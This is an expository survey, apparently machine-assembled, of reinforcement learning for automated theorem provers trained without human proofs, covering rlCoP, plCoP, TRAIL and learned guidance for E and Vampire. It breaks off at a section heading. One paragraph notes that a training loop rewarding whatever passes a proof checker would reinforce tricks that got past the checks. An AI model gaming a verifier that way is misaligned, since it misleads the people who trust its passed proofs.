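# Reinforcement learning for automated theorem proving without human proof data, and where such systems stall

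## Proof search as a learning problem, and what counts as human proof data

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. For decades the strongest programs relied on search rules designed by experts, and later many also learned from proofs that people had written. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, can work without those written proofs. The program attempts a theorem, a proof checker accepts or rejects the result, and the accepted proofs become training data for the next round. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) presented what they believed was the first convincing large-scale use of the method on general mathematics, and other systems followed. These systems tend to improve quickly at first and then stall, meaning that more training or search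 solves few or no new problems. Explaining the stall first requires knowing what such a system learns from and how much of that people supplied.

### A proof as a sequence of moves

A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed logical language, and a computer can check every step. People usually write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as HOL4, HOL Light or Lean that keeps track of the statements still to be proved, called goals. The user works backwards from the theorem by entering tactics, commands that either prove a goal or replace it with new subgoals. Many tactics take premises as arguments, which are definitions or previously proved theorems. Once the user has proved all the subgoals, the original theorem follows.

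*Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) uses the claim that x + 0 = x for every natural number x as its illustration in HOL Light. The proof goes by induction, even though the claim looks true by definition. HOL Light defines addition by recursion on the first number, and *Package natural-add-def* (Leslie-Hurd) lists the two equations: 0 + n = n, and suc m + n = suc (m + n), where suc m is the number after m. Neither applies to x + 0 while x is unknown, so one shows the claim for 0, and then shows that if it holds for n it also holds for suc n.

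| State: the open goals | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0 = x for all x | Apply the induction theorem, using the tactic MATCH_MP_TAC | Two subgoals replace the goal |
| (1) 0 + 0 = 0; (2) if n + 0 = n, then suc n + 0 = suc n | ARITH_TAC, a tactic for simple arithmetic, on (1) | Goal (1) closes |
| (2) if n + 0 = n, then suc n + 0 = suc n | ARITH_TAC on (2) | Goal (2) closes |
| None | None | Reward 1 |

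A proof attempt that runs out of time or steps before closing every goal receives a reward of 0. The difficulty of a statement depends a good deal on the definitions it uses. In the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial, addition is defined by recursion on the second number, so a + 0 = a holds by definition, while 0 + n = n needs induction.

Lean tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, but a buggy tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because every tactic must produce a complete proof term, which is checked by a small kernel that does nothing else. This makes the reward unusually reliable for reinforcement learning, since no person or learned model has to judge the answer. However, the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement and cannot tell whether that statement means what its author intended. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious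 ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in a sandbox and rechecking it against a trusted copy of the statement. This advice matters for training because a loop that rewards whatever passes would also reinforce any trick that got past the checks.

These states, actions and rewards make proof search a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, define the two functions that an agent learns in this setting. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action a available in state s. A value function V(s) is the mean reward from s onwards if the agent follows its policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the chance of completing the proof. In the example, a good policy puts most of its probability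 on induction in the first state, and a good value function is near 1 for the second, where arithmetic will finish both subgoals.

The reward in theorem proving is typically a binary signal on completed proofs, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Some researchers also reward partial progress. In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) give their agent a small extra reward for each subgoal it closes.

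### Search and learning in a loop

A policy on its own commits to one line of play. Monte Carlo tree search explores many, and spends its attempts on branches that look promising or have had few tries. Each simulation starts at the current state and descends the tree, taking the action with the highest score at every node, until it reaches a state outside the tree. The search adds that state and estimates its worth, either by playing random moves to the end or by using a learned value function. It then adds the estimate to the running totals of every node on the path. Anthony and colleagues use the standard score:

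UCT(s,a) = r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, n(s,a) is the number of times the search took action a there, r(s,a) is the total reward from those tries, and c is a constant. Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It took one action 80 times, for a total reward of 40, and another 20 times, for a total reward of 6. With c = 1 the scores are 0.74 and 0.78, so the search tries the second action next, despite its lower average reward, because 20 tries give little evidence. A learned policy adds a bonus proportional to π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1), which shrinks as the search tries the action more often.

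That bonus can make search much stronger. Anthony and colleagues tested it on the board game Hex, using a 9 × 9 grid, and search with a learned policy won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The network halved the speed of the search, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the same opponent.

Anthony and colleagues combined tree search and a neural network in a loop they called expert iteration. The search is the expert, which is slow but strong, and the network is the apprentice. The search chooses moves for a large set of positions, the network trains to predict those choices, and the updated network then guides a stronger search. They say the speed of improvement depends on the gap between the network and the improved search, which limits how much the network can gain in a round, and on the accuracy of the imitation, which determines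 how much of that gap it closes. The loop can therefore stall if search proves nothing beyond what the network would have proved anyway, because the network then has almost nothing new to learn in the next round.

To apply the recipe to theorem proving, one needs a collection of statements to prove. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) run proof searches on these statements, retrain the model on the successful ones and repeat. At the same compute budget, this beats searching without retraining by a wide margin. In Hex, every search returns a preferred move, so every position yields a training example, but Polu and colleagues leave failed searches out of the training data because they contain no proof to imitate.

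### Three kinds of formal system

What counts as a move depends on the formal system, and researchers have used three kinds.

Automatic provers for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", apply a fixed calculus without human input. Kaliszyk and colleagues use a connection tableau calculus, which works by refutation. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and builds a tree in which every branch must end in a contradiction. To derive Q from P and "P implies Q", it can start from not-Q and connect that with the Q in the implication. This leaves not-P open, and connecting not-P with P closes the tree. Each move is small, and the given formulas determine which moves are legal.

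Proof assistants with tactics allow much larger proof steps. One command can set up an induction or run a whole arithmetic procedure. Polu and colleagues report that Lean proofs are typically a tenth as long as proofs in Metamath, a formal language without such high-level commands. Shorter proofs are easier to find by search, but the agent must also choose each tactic's arguments.

Minimal axiom systems, by contrast, give the prover very few actions. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) uses propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which concludes Y from X and X → Y. The agent has four actions: it can push one of the three axioms onto a stack of formulas, or apply the rule to the top two. A proof of A → A takes five actions, using the first axiom twice, the second axiom once, and modus ponens twice. Every valid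 formula of propositional logic has a proof in this system, though not necessarily a short one. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with length, from 1,024 for five actions to about a trillion for twenty, although many of them are illegal.

### Why success at Go does not carry over directly

The obvious precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started from a neural network with random weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a board position, the network returns move probabilities (the policy) and an expected result (the value). A tree search of 800 simulations picks each move. When a game ends, the rules determine the score, −1, 0 or +1, and the network trains to predict that score and to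 match the search's choice of moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In Go, after 21 million training games, it beat an earlier self-taught DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

Polu and colleagues call formal mathematics game-like because a computer can check the result, but they argue that naively transferring methods from games is unlikely to work.

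One difficulty is that a prover has no opponent. AlphaZero always played an opponent of its own strength, and somebody wins every game of Go, so its training data contained successes from the start. If every statement given to a prover is too hard, every attempt earns 0, and Polu and colleagues see no obvious way for the prover to produce easier intermediate statements for itself. They think the key role of self-play is that it automatically supplies a curriculum, a series of tasks whose difficulty rises with the learner's ability. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) likewise distinguishes two-player games, where self-play generates the curriculum, from single-agent problems such as the puzzle Sokoban, where researchers have used a curriculum without self-play. Polu and colleagues give the prover extra statements of varied difficulty, without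 proofs. This works when the difficulty varies widely enough, so whoever supplies the statements must provide that range.

Theorem proving also has far more possible actions than board games. AlphaZero's network covers 362 moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. A tactic may need a term that appears nowhere in the goal, such as a number that witnesses an existence claim or a lemma to prove along the way, and the possible terms are unlimited. Even when an agent only picks premises from a library, Bansal and colleagues count about 10,000 candidates per step on average, or about 50 million possible pairs. They conclude that the usual ways of exploring, such as occasionally taking a random action, do not work for premise selection. A smaller formal system can avoid the unbounded choice. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) use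 one called Peano, which lists a finite set of actions in every state, though they warn that with a large library even a finite list can become too long to handle.

A failed proof search gives an agent less to learn from than a lost game of Go. The lost game is a win for the other side, so it carries information about the positions both players passed through. A failed proof search usually ends in a timeout, which looks the same whether the statement is false, its proof is too long for the budget, or the agent made one bad choice early on. In early batches, the agent trained by Poesia and colleagues proved only around 10 to 20% of the statements it tried, and with the plain method the rest gave no training examples. They recover some of the loss by hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one theorem as a successful proof of whatever it did derive. Bansal and colleagues note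 that in the extreme case, when the agent proves no new theorems, there is no new training data and learning stalls.

Chess has one starting position, but the rules of a formal system don't specify which statement to work on. Poesia and colleagues regard this as the crucial and neglected difference between theorem proving and board games. Choosing statements at random works poorly because most randomly generated equalities are false, like 2 + 1 = 0, and many of the true ones are trivial, like 0 = 0.

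### What "from scratch" leaves in

Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, and they listed the domain knowledge it started with: the rules, an encoding shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on game length. Theorem provers described in similar terms have started with different prior knowledge, and often more of it.

Every system needs axioms and rules of inference, which correspond to the rules of chess. Most also receive statements to practise on. If a statement comes from a human library, somebody thought it true and worth recording, and the lemmas needed to prove it often appear shortly before it because people built the library in that order. Researchers also filter the statements. Two agents, for example, never train on a false statement, because all their training problems were already known to have proofs. Kaliszyk and colleagues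 train on problems from the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics, that other automatic provers had already solved. Wu and colleagues keep 1,342 HOL4 theorems known to be provable with their chosen tactics.

Hand-made tactics encode much human proof strategy. For example, an agent that can call an induction tactic does not have to discover induction. Engineered features and heuristics also contain human knowledge, but less visibly. Kaliszyk and colleagues represent formulas with hand-chosen features and tune several constants by experiment. Bansal and colleagues suggest premises with tf-idf, a document-retrieval formula that ranks premises by the symbols they share with the goal and gives rare symbols more weight.

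Pretraining on text brings in far more human mathematics, and its exact content is harder to determine. Polu and colleagues first train on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and 72 billion of mathematical text. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's (2024) reinforcement-learning system for formal mathematics, also builds on a pretrained language model.

Full proofs are the richest input because they record which step a person took in each state. Bansal and colleagues think human proofs help mainly by showing which premises are relevant at each step. Polu and colleagues use human proofs from Lean's library mathlib, and their statement that their method needs no ground-truth proofs applies only to the additional statements.

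A system trains *without human proofs* if its training data contains no human-written derivations, even if people supply other inputs. In the strictest case, *axioms only*, the system also generates its own training problems.

| System | Training statements | Tactics | Other hand-made aids | Pretraining | Human proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rlCoP, by Kaliszyk and colleagues | Human | None | Formula features, tuned constants | None | None |
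| TacticZero, by Wu and colleagues | Human | Human | Rewards for partial progress | On library statements | None |
| The HOL Light prover of Bansal and colleagues | Human | Human | tf-idf ranking of premises | None | None |
| Minimo, by Poesia and colleagues | Its own | None | Fixed bands of difficulty | None | None |
| The agent of Ota and colleagues | Its own | None | Tests for a useful theorem | None | None |
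| The Lean prover of Polu and colleagues | Human and computer-generated | Human | Generator of practice inequalities | On web and mathematical text | Yes |

Systems described as learning without human proof data differ in what else they take from humans. Kaliszyk and colleagues claim "practically no domain heuristics" for rlCoP, by which they mean the rules that guide its search, since people wrote the problems and designed the features. "From scratch" in the full title of the TacticZero paper means without human proofs, but Wu and colleagues pretrained the agent's formula encoder on 4,360 definitions and theorems. Minimo starts from the axioms and a randomly initialized network, and its designers use human-written theorems only to test it. Ota and colleagues are stricter than most about human priors, but they still chose the criterion for which theorems are useful enough to keep.

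A flat learning curve can therefore have different explanations. An agent with a fixed list of human statements may stop improving because the remaining ones need more search than its budget allows, or because it has solved nearly everything solvable on the list. Minimo invents its own statements, so it cannot run out of them. If its progress slows, one has to look at the kind of statements it invents or the length of the proofs they need.

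## Learning to guide a first-order prover from its own attempts

The first-order prover rlCoP, by Kaliszyk and colleagues, improved sharply for about five rounds of training and then hardly at all, with half of its problems still unsolved. It trained only on problems known to have proofs, so unprovable statements cannot explain the plateau. Later researchers changed the training data, the learner, the search budget and the proof calculus, and some of their experiments show which of these had limited the prover's performance.

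### The connection tableau

rlCoP builds on leanCoP, a prover whose core takes seven lines of the programming language Prolog. The prover first translates the axioms and the negated conjecture into clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or" (∨), and a literal is a basic statement such as P(x) or its negation ¬P(x). The tree that it builds, the tableau, consists of literals, and a branch closes when it contains a literal together with its negation.

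The prover works on the literal at the tip of one open branch, the current goal, which it has to contradict. An extension step connects the goal with an opposite literal in some clause, substituting for variables where needed to make the two match. The clause's remaining literals become new goals below it. A reduction step closes the branch by matching the goal with an opposite literal higher up on the same branch.

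Kaliszyk and colleagues illustrate the calculus with six clauses:

1. P(x)
2. R(x, y) ∨ ¬P(x) ∨ Q(y)
3. S(x) ∨ ¬Q(b)
4. ¬S(x) ∨ ¬Q(x)
5. ¬Q(x) ∨ ¬R(a, x)
6. ¬R(a, x) ∨ Q(x)

Seven steps starting from clause 1 are enough to show that these clauses contradict one another. The prover renames a clause's variables each time it uses the clause.

| Current goal | Step | Goals still open |
|---|---|---|
| P(x) | Extension with clause 2 | R(x, y) and Q(y) |
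| R(x, y) | Extension with clause 6; x becomes a | Q(y) under R(a, y), and the other Q(y) |
| Q(y) under R(a, y) | Extension with clause 5 | ¬R(a, y), and the other Q(y) |
| ¬R(a, y) | Reduction against R(a, y) | Q(y) |
| Q(y) | Extension with clause 3; y becomes b | S(z) |
| S(z) | Extension with clause 4 | ¬Q(z) |
| ¬Q(z) | Reduction against Q(b); z becomes b | None |

The goal R(x, y) also matches clause 5, so the prover had a choice there. Such choices matter because a substitution applies to the whole tableau, so closing one branch can make another impossible to close. Provers of this kind therefore backtrack a lot.

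leanCoP organises the backtracking by iterative deepening: it tries every tableau up to some depth and then raises the limit. This guarantees that it eventually finds a proof if there is one, but it has to work through all the shorter candidates before it reaches a long proof. Kaliszyk and colleagues gave up the guarantee. Their "bare prover" picks steps at random and can go to any depth. Given the clauses P(0), ¬P(x) ∨ P(s(x)) and ¬P(0), it could finish in one step by connecting the first clause with the third. It could also keep using the second clause and produce P(s(0)), P(s(s(0))) and so on for ever. The idea was that the prover would learn to avoid such branches from experience.

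### Playouts, bigsteps and the selection formula

rlCoP adds Monte Carlo tree search to the bare prover. After 2,000 simulations, or playouts, the prover makes a "bigstep", which commits it to one inference, much as a chess program moves after thinking. The next 2,000 playouts start from the new tableau. The prover never takes a bigstep back, so a bad one can put the proof out of reach.

Within a playout, the search picks the inference i with the highest score:

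w_i / n_i + c · p_i · √( ln N / n_i )

This is the standard score with one new factor, p_i, the policy's probability for the inference. As before, the other terms are the total reward w_i, the number of tries n_i and the number of visits N to the parent state. In rlCoP the policy scales the exploration term, whereas in the Hex program it added a separate bonus to the score. An inference with a low probability therefore gets little exploration, even if the search has rarely tried it. Before there is a policy, every p_i is 1. With learned guidance, Kaliszyk and colleagues set c to 2.

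Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. Inference A has 20 visits, a total reward of 6 and a probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. Inference B has 5 visits, a total reward of 1 and a probability of 0.4, so its score is 0.20 + 0.77 = 0.97. The search tries B, even though its average reward and probability are both lower. If B's average stays at 0.2, four more visits bring its score below A's.

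rlCoP initially estimates the value of an unfinished tableau as 0.95 raised to the power of the number of open goals, so a tableau with ten open goals gets 0.60, however easy or hard those goals are. A learned value function later replaces this formula.

### What the learner trains on

After each round, rlCoP extracts training data from the tableaux at which it made bigsteps. The policy target for an inference is its number of visits divided by the average number of visits per inference at that tableau. If three inferences received 1,500, 300 and 200 visits, their targets are 2.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The policy thus learns to predict which inferences the search visited most. rlCoP collects these targets from failed searches as well as successful ones.

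The value target is 0 if the search found no proof. If it found one, the target is 0.99 to the power of the number of inferences left, so a tableau 20 inferences from a finished proof has a target of 0.82.

Kaliszyk and colleagues used XGBoost as the learner, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Most of the hand-designed features count chains of up to three symbols in the formulas, and a few others record properties such as the number of open goals and their size. The group briefly tried deep networks and found them slower and no better on this data. Even with boosted trees, the guided prover makes about 16,000 inferences per second, compared with 64,000 for mlCoP, the version of leanCoP that served as the hand-designed baseline.

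### The Mizar experiments

Kaliszyk and colleagues did most of their tuning on 2,003 related problems from the Mizar library, known as M2k. With a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem, mlCoP solved 876 problems and the bare prover solved 434. Tree search without learning solved 770. With a learned policy and value function, rlCoP solved 1,037 problems at iteration 1, 1,210 at iteration 10 and 1,235 at iteration 20. More than half of the gain over unlearned search came in the first iteration, and the last ten iterations added 25 problems.

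Most of the benefit came from the policy. The best iteration solved 1,087 problems with a learned policy alone and 856 with a learned value function alone. The policy and value function also adapted to each other during training. Replacing the final system's policy with the best one from the policy-only runs reduced the number of problems solved from 1,235 to 1,182.

These runs trained and measured the prover on the same problems. To test it on unseen problems, the group split Miz40, a larger set of 32,524 Mizar problems, into 29,272 for training and 3,252 for testing. mlCoP solved 1,143 of the test problems, and rlCoP without learning solved 804. With training, rlCoP solved 1,354 after one iteration and 1,624 at iteration 5. Over iterations 6 to 10, the count stayed between 1,577 and 1,621, ending at 1,621.

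The best result is 42% above the baseline, while Kaliszyk and colleagues say published improvements in the field are usually between 3 and 10%. The comparison gives both provers the same number of inferences, but 200,000 inferences take rlCoP about 12 seconds and mlCoP about 3. Extra time helps mlCoP only a little, however. With twenty times as many inferences, it solved 43% of Miz40, while rlCoP solved 50% of problems it had never trained on.

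rlCoP also solved only about half of its training problems after ten iterations of practice on them (14,487 of 29,272), so its plateau did not come from memorising the training set and failing to generalise. Other provers had found proofs for the remaining problems, but they used different calculi, mostly with many strategies and high time limits, and the shortest tableau proof of the same theorem may be far longer. The training curve alone doesn't show which proofs were out of reach for the search budget and which ones better guidance would have found.

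### How far rlCoP was from E and Vampire

The mature provers E and Vampire had originally solved most of Miz40. Each has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and reflects decades of work on heuristics. Kaliszyk and colleagues ran both for 3 seconds per problem. Vampire, and E in its automatic mode, each solved more than 2,900 of the 3,252 test problems, while rlCoP solved 1,624.

They then switched off parts of E. With a default term ordering, simple clause selection and no literal selection, it still solved 2,330 problems. When they also restricted its orderings, which limit how it may apply equations and combine clauses, it solved between 1,200 and 1,300, fewer than rlCoP and close to mlCoP's total. Almost every problem in Miz40 involves equality, so rules for handling equations help a great deal there. leanCoP's calculus has no such rules, so it has to reason step by step from the axioms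 of equality.

Miz40 favours E and Vampire because it contains only problems that similar provers had solved, and keeps just the axioms needed for the proofs they found. MPTP2078 is fairer because its 2,078 problems come from selected Mizar articles whether or not any program can solve them. In *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover*, Zombori, Urban and Brown (2020) reported that E's automatic mode solved 998 of these problems, rlCoP solved 763 after 20 iterations, and leanCoP solved 612. E's lead over rlCoP is smaller than on Miz40 but still large.

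These experiments use the "bushy" version of MPTP2078, in which each problem comes with only the earlier results that its human-written proof needed. A prover that never sees a human proof can therefore still benefit from one, because it doesn't have to pick out the relevant premises itself.

### Cleaner training data in plCoP

Zombori and colleagues rebuilt rlCoP in Prolog as plCoP and tested several changes one at a time. The most important was to train the policy only on searches that found a proof. The visit counts from a failed search show only which moves the old policy and value function rated highly, so training the policy on them would reinforce those ratings without any evidence that they were right. plCoP still trains the value function on failed searches, where a label of 0 encourages later searches to look elsewhere. It does not use hindsight relabelling to get policy data from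 failures.

A second change is that plCoP trains on every step of each proof it finds. rlCoP left out steps that were found inside a playout before the prover had made the corresponding bigsteps, which often happens with the last part of a proof.

On M2k, the plain reimplementation solved at most 959 problems in ten iterations. Discarding the policy data from failures raised this to 1,118, even though the learner had fewer examples. Including all proof steps alone gave 1,053, and both changes together gave 1,254. The calculus, the learner and the inference limit were the same in all runs, so a considerable part of the original plateau came from poor training data.

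plCoP also gained a rewriting rule, which uses an equation X = Y to replace X by Y, or Y by X, anywhere inside a goal. The rule proves nothing that the equality axioms could not already prove, but it shortens proofs at the price of more choices at each step. Rewriting raised the baseline from 959 to 1,045, and combined with the better data it reached 1,359. A further ten iterations brought the total to 1,450, compared with 1,235 for rlCoP after twenty. On MPTP2078, plCoP solved 854 problems in twenty iterations, which is 12% more than rlCoP and still short of E's 998.

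rlCoP applies reduction steps as soon as they are possible, which can force an unwanted substitution. The group let plCoP learn when to apply them, but this made no improvement on M2k. They found that reductions in these proofs rarely involve variables, so applying them at once does no harm.

### Overconfident policies

Zombori, Urban and Olšák (2021), in *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover*, replaced plCoP's boosted trees with a graph neural network. The network reads a formula as a graph of its clauses, terms and symbols, so it needs no hand-made features and does not depend on symbol names. They expected it to do better than the trees, but at first it did worse. After ten iterations on M2k, with only 20,000 inferences per problem, it solved 1,050 problems, compared with 1,171 for the trees.

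The difference lay in how sure the two policies were. Entropy measures this. For probabilities p_1 to p_n it is

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_n ln p_n)

The average entropy of the network's policy fell from 0.91 at iteration 1 to 0.32 at iteration 10, while that of the boosted trees fell only from 1.41 to 1.14. For comparison, four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. In the selection formula, a very confident policy nearly eliminates exploration. With c = 2 and N = 100, an inference with a probability of 0.01 and a single visit gets an exploration bonus of only 0.04. If the policy is wrong about that inference, the search is unlikely to reveal the mistake, and the next round of training will not correct it.

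Zombori and colleagues therefore added α · H to the quantity that policy training maximises, so that training penalises confidence that the data do not support. They trained each version on M2k and also tested it on MPTP2078, which they had not used for training.

| Policy | Average entropy on M2k | Solved on M2k | Solved on MPTP2078 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.14 | 1,171 | 491 |
| Network, α = 0 | 0.32 | 1,050 | 230 |
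| Network, α = 0.3 | 0.78 | 1,170 | 276 |
| Network, α = 0.7 | 1.20 | 1,228 | 399 |
| Network, α = 2.0 | 1.50 | 1,086 | 362 |

The best setting improved the network by 17% on the problems it had trained on and by 73% on unfamiliar ones, where overconfident predictions are presumably more common. The boosted trees still did better on MPTP2078. Flattening all the probabilities by a fixed amount helped much less, improving results on M2k by about 3%.

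Another test suggests that little of the policy's detail matters. The group kept the network's ranking of the inferences but replaced its probabilities with fixed random ones of a chosen entropy. This crude policy solved 1,154 problems on M2k, more than the unregularised network solved with its own probabilities.

The final experiment used Miz40 again, with the same training and test split as Kaliszyk and colleagues. The counts below are test problems solved.

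| System | Inference limit | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rlCoP | 200,000 | 804 | 1,354 | 1,519 | 1,566 | 1,624 | 1,591 | 1,621 |
| plCoP, boosted trees | 20,000 | 554 | 947 | 1,124 | 1,158 | 1,204 | 1,212 | 1,204 |
| plCoP, network with α = 0.7 | 20,000 | 554 | 969 | 1,375 | 1,611 | 1,730 | 1,767 | – |

The regularised network overtook rlCoP with a tenth of the search. It also levelled off, though at a higher count, which was partly why the group stopped after iteration 8. They then gave the trained systems rlCoP's full limit of 200,000 inferences. The boosted trees then solved 1,499 problems, up from 1,204, and the network solved 1,907, or 59% of the test set, up from 1,767.

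This comparison separates the effect of more search from the effect of changing the learner. Ten times more search added 24% for the weaker guide and 8% for the stronger one. With the same limit and calculus, changing the learner added 408 problems. Connection tableaux could therefore prove more within 200,000 inferences than rlCoP did at its plateau, although some of the stronger guide's advantage over rlCoP itself must come from plCoP's rewriting rule and cleaner data.

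### Saturation provers and TRAIL

E and Vampire use a different method, called saturation. A set of clauses is saturated if it already contains every conclusion that can be derived from it with the inference rules. The prover works towards this state and stops early if it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. It keeps processed clauses and waiting clauses in separate collections. At each step it selects a waiting clause, combines it with the processed ones in every way the rules allow, and adds the conclusions to the waiting collection. For example, given P, ¬P ∨ Q and ¬Q, it can derive Q from the first two clauses and then the empty clause from Q and ¬Q.

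A saturation prover has no branches to close and never has to undo a step. A useless clause uses time and memory but never blocks the proof. The important decision is which clause to select next, since the waiting clauses can number in the thousands or millions within seconds. Hand-made heuristics mostly alternate between selecting the oldest clause and the one with the fewest symbols.

TRAIL, a system from IBM Research and several universities, learns this choice by reinforcement learning. The version in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2019) solved around 15% more problems than earlier reinforcement-learning provers, but it still relied on hand-made features. Abdelaziz, Crouse and colleagues (2021) replaced these features with a graph neural network in *Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover*.

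An action in TRAIL is a pair of an inference rule and a waiting clause. The network compares each action with every processed clause and keeps the highest match as the action's score, so its preferences can change as the proof develops. E carries out the inferences with its own guidance switched off. The policy starts from random weights, and after each iteration TRAIL minimises the loss

L = −E[ r · ln P(a|s) ] − λ · E[ H ]

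where P(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, E is an average over steps, H is the entropy of the policy and λ is a small constant. The reward r is 0 for every step of a failed attempt and for every step that did not contribute to the final proof. For the steps that did contribute, it is larger the faster the prover finished.

Abdelaziz and colleagues compared TRAIL with other provers at 100 seconds per problem and 20 iterations of learning. These are the results of the best iteration:

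| Prover | Method | Learns | MPTP2078 | M2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mlCoP | Tableau | No | 502 | 1,034 |
| rlCoP | Tableau | Yes | 622 | 1,253 |
| plCoP | Tableau | Yes | 860 | 1,372 |
| Beagle | Saturation | No | 742 | 1,543 |
| E | Saturation | No | 1,036 | 1,819 |
| TRAIL | Saturation | Yes | 1,167 | 1,776 |

The mlCoP figures are the same as those in earlier papers for runs with fixed inference limits, so that row may not be a true 100-second comparison.

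On MPTP2078, TRAIL beat E by 13%. Abdelaziz and colleagues report a lead of up to 17%, but that figure includes every problem TRAIL solved in any of its 20 iterations, whereas E had only one run. They believe TRAIL was the first prover to learn its guidance from scratch and outperform a state-of-the-art traditional prover. TRAIL also solved more than 200 MPTP2078 problems that E missed, which suggests that it had not just rediscovered E's heuristics. On M2k, which contains only problems that existing provers could solve, E did slightly better.

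It is harder to say how much of TRAIL's lead over rlCoP and plCoP comes from learning. Without any learning, E solves about twice as many MPTP2078 problems as mlCoP, and TRAIL inherits E's inference rules. The results include no run of TRAIL with a random policy, so the contribution of the calculus remains unmeasured. Individual design choices within TRAIL had smaller effects. Across all iterations, it solved 1,213 problems with the new graph network, 1,155 with the old hand-made features and 998 with a standard graph network. With exploration turned off during training, it solved 57 fewer problems.

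### Learned guidance inside a mature prover

More recent work starts from a strong prover and lets it improve on its own heuristics. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, spent several months alternating between proof search and training with ENIGMA, a system that learns clause selection for E from E's own successful proofs. ENIGMA works best when it and the hand-made heuristics each choose roughly half of the clauses. Their strongest single method proved 60% of the theorems in the Mizar library in 120 seconds each, given the premises used in the human proofs. The half of Miz40 that rlCoP proved amounts to about 28% of the same library.

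*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) replaces Vampire's hand-made clause selection with a neural network. Unlike TRAIL, the network scores each clause once and never revises the score. Suda argues that established provers also ignore the changing state of the proof, and that decades of experiments have found little use for it. Scoring each clause only once also takes little compute, which matters in a prover as fast as Vampire. The network used about a third of the computing budget, but on problems that Vampire could solve both with and without it, the guided version needed on average 5.5 times fewer clause selections.

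Suda trained on TPTP, a library of problems from many fields. The first round learned from proofs that Vampire's default strategy had found. After training, the prover solved 20% more unseen problems than that strategy, with a limit of about 10 seconds per problem. A separate run started from a random network without those proofs. It also overtook the default strategy, but ended up solving fewer problems than the run that had them. Suda credits TPTP for this success, because it contains enough problems that even a nearly random prover can solve, and others just hard enough to solve after learning from those. In a longer run over the whole library, the system proved 49 problems that no prover had solved before.

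Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, applied the same method to four collections of problems and measured where the gains end. On unseen problems from the Mizar library, training doubled the number solved, from 1,543 out of 5,000 with Vampire's default strategy to 3,101. On unseen problems from the proof assistant Isabelle, the gain was 25%. Performance on Mizar was still improving after 25 iterations, but performance on Isabelle was almost flat from iteration 5. The group reads this as a sign of overfitting, since they had trained on 15,000 of more than 276,000 available Isabelle problems.

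The network's training did not transfer to other collections. As a model improved on its own collection, it got worse on the others, until it solved fewer problems there than Vampire with no learned guidance. TRAIL did transfer in a similar test, solving 1,048 problems on MPTP2078 after training only on M2k, but both sets come from Mizar and share its encoding. The Vampire group suspects that its networks mainly learn to handle the peculiarities of an encoding, and learn less about how to control a prover in general. A single model trained on all four collections came within 5% of the specialised model on each, so the networks were large enough to handle all four.

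They also repeated, in a stronger form, the question Kaliszyk and colleagues had raised by switching off E's orderings. Without ordering restrictions, Vampire solved 40% of TPTP, compared with 55% for the default strategy. Learned guidance raised the unrestricted version to 61%, more than the default strategy without guidance. But the default strategy reached 70% with guidance of its own, so the hand-made rules still helped.

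In practice Vampire runs many strategies in turn, which reduces the benefit of learning. Guidance improved the default strategy by 28% on TPTP, but a set of five complementary strategies by only 14%. The group then searched for new strategies for 20 days, both with and without learned guidance. The unguided strategies together solved 12,720 of the 15,500 problems, and adding the guided ones raised the total by 4%, to 13,247. With a limit of about 12 seconds per problem, the combined schedule's advantage rose to 12%. Guidance therefore helps a single strategy mostly by finding, within seconds, proofs that a wide enough search with other settings would also have found.

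## Choosing tactics and premises in a proof assistant

The first-order provers mostly trained on problems that came with little more than the premises their proofs needed. In a proof assistant, the agent has to search the whole library for useful premises. In HOL Light, this search strongly affected how well learning without human proofs worked. Bansal and colleagues trained a loop that stalled after proving 7.0% of the validation theorems. When they added a simple way of trying out new premises, the loop reached 56.3%.

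### Few tactics, many premises

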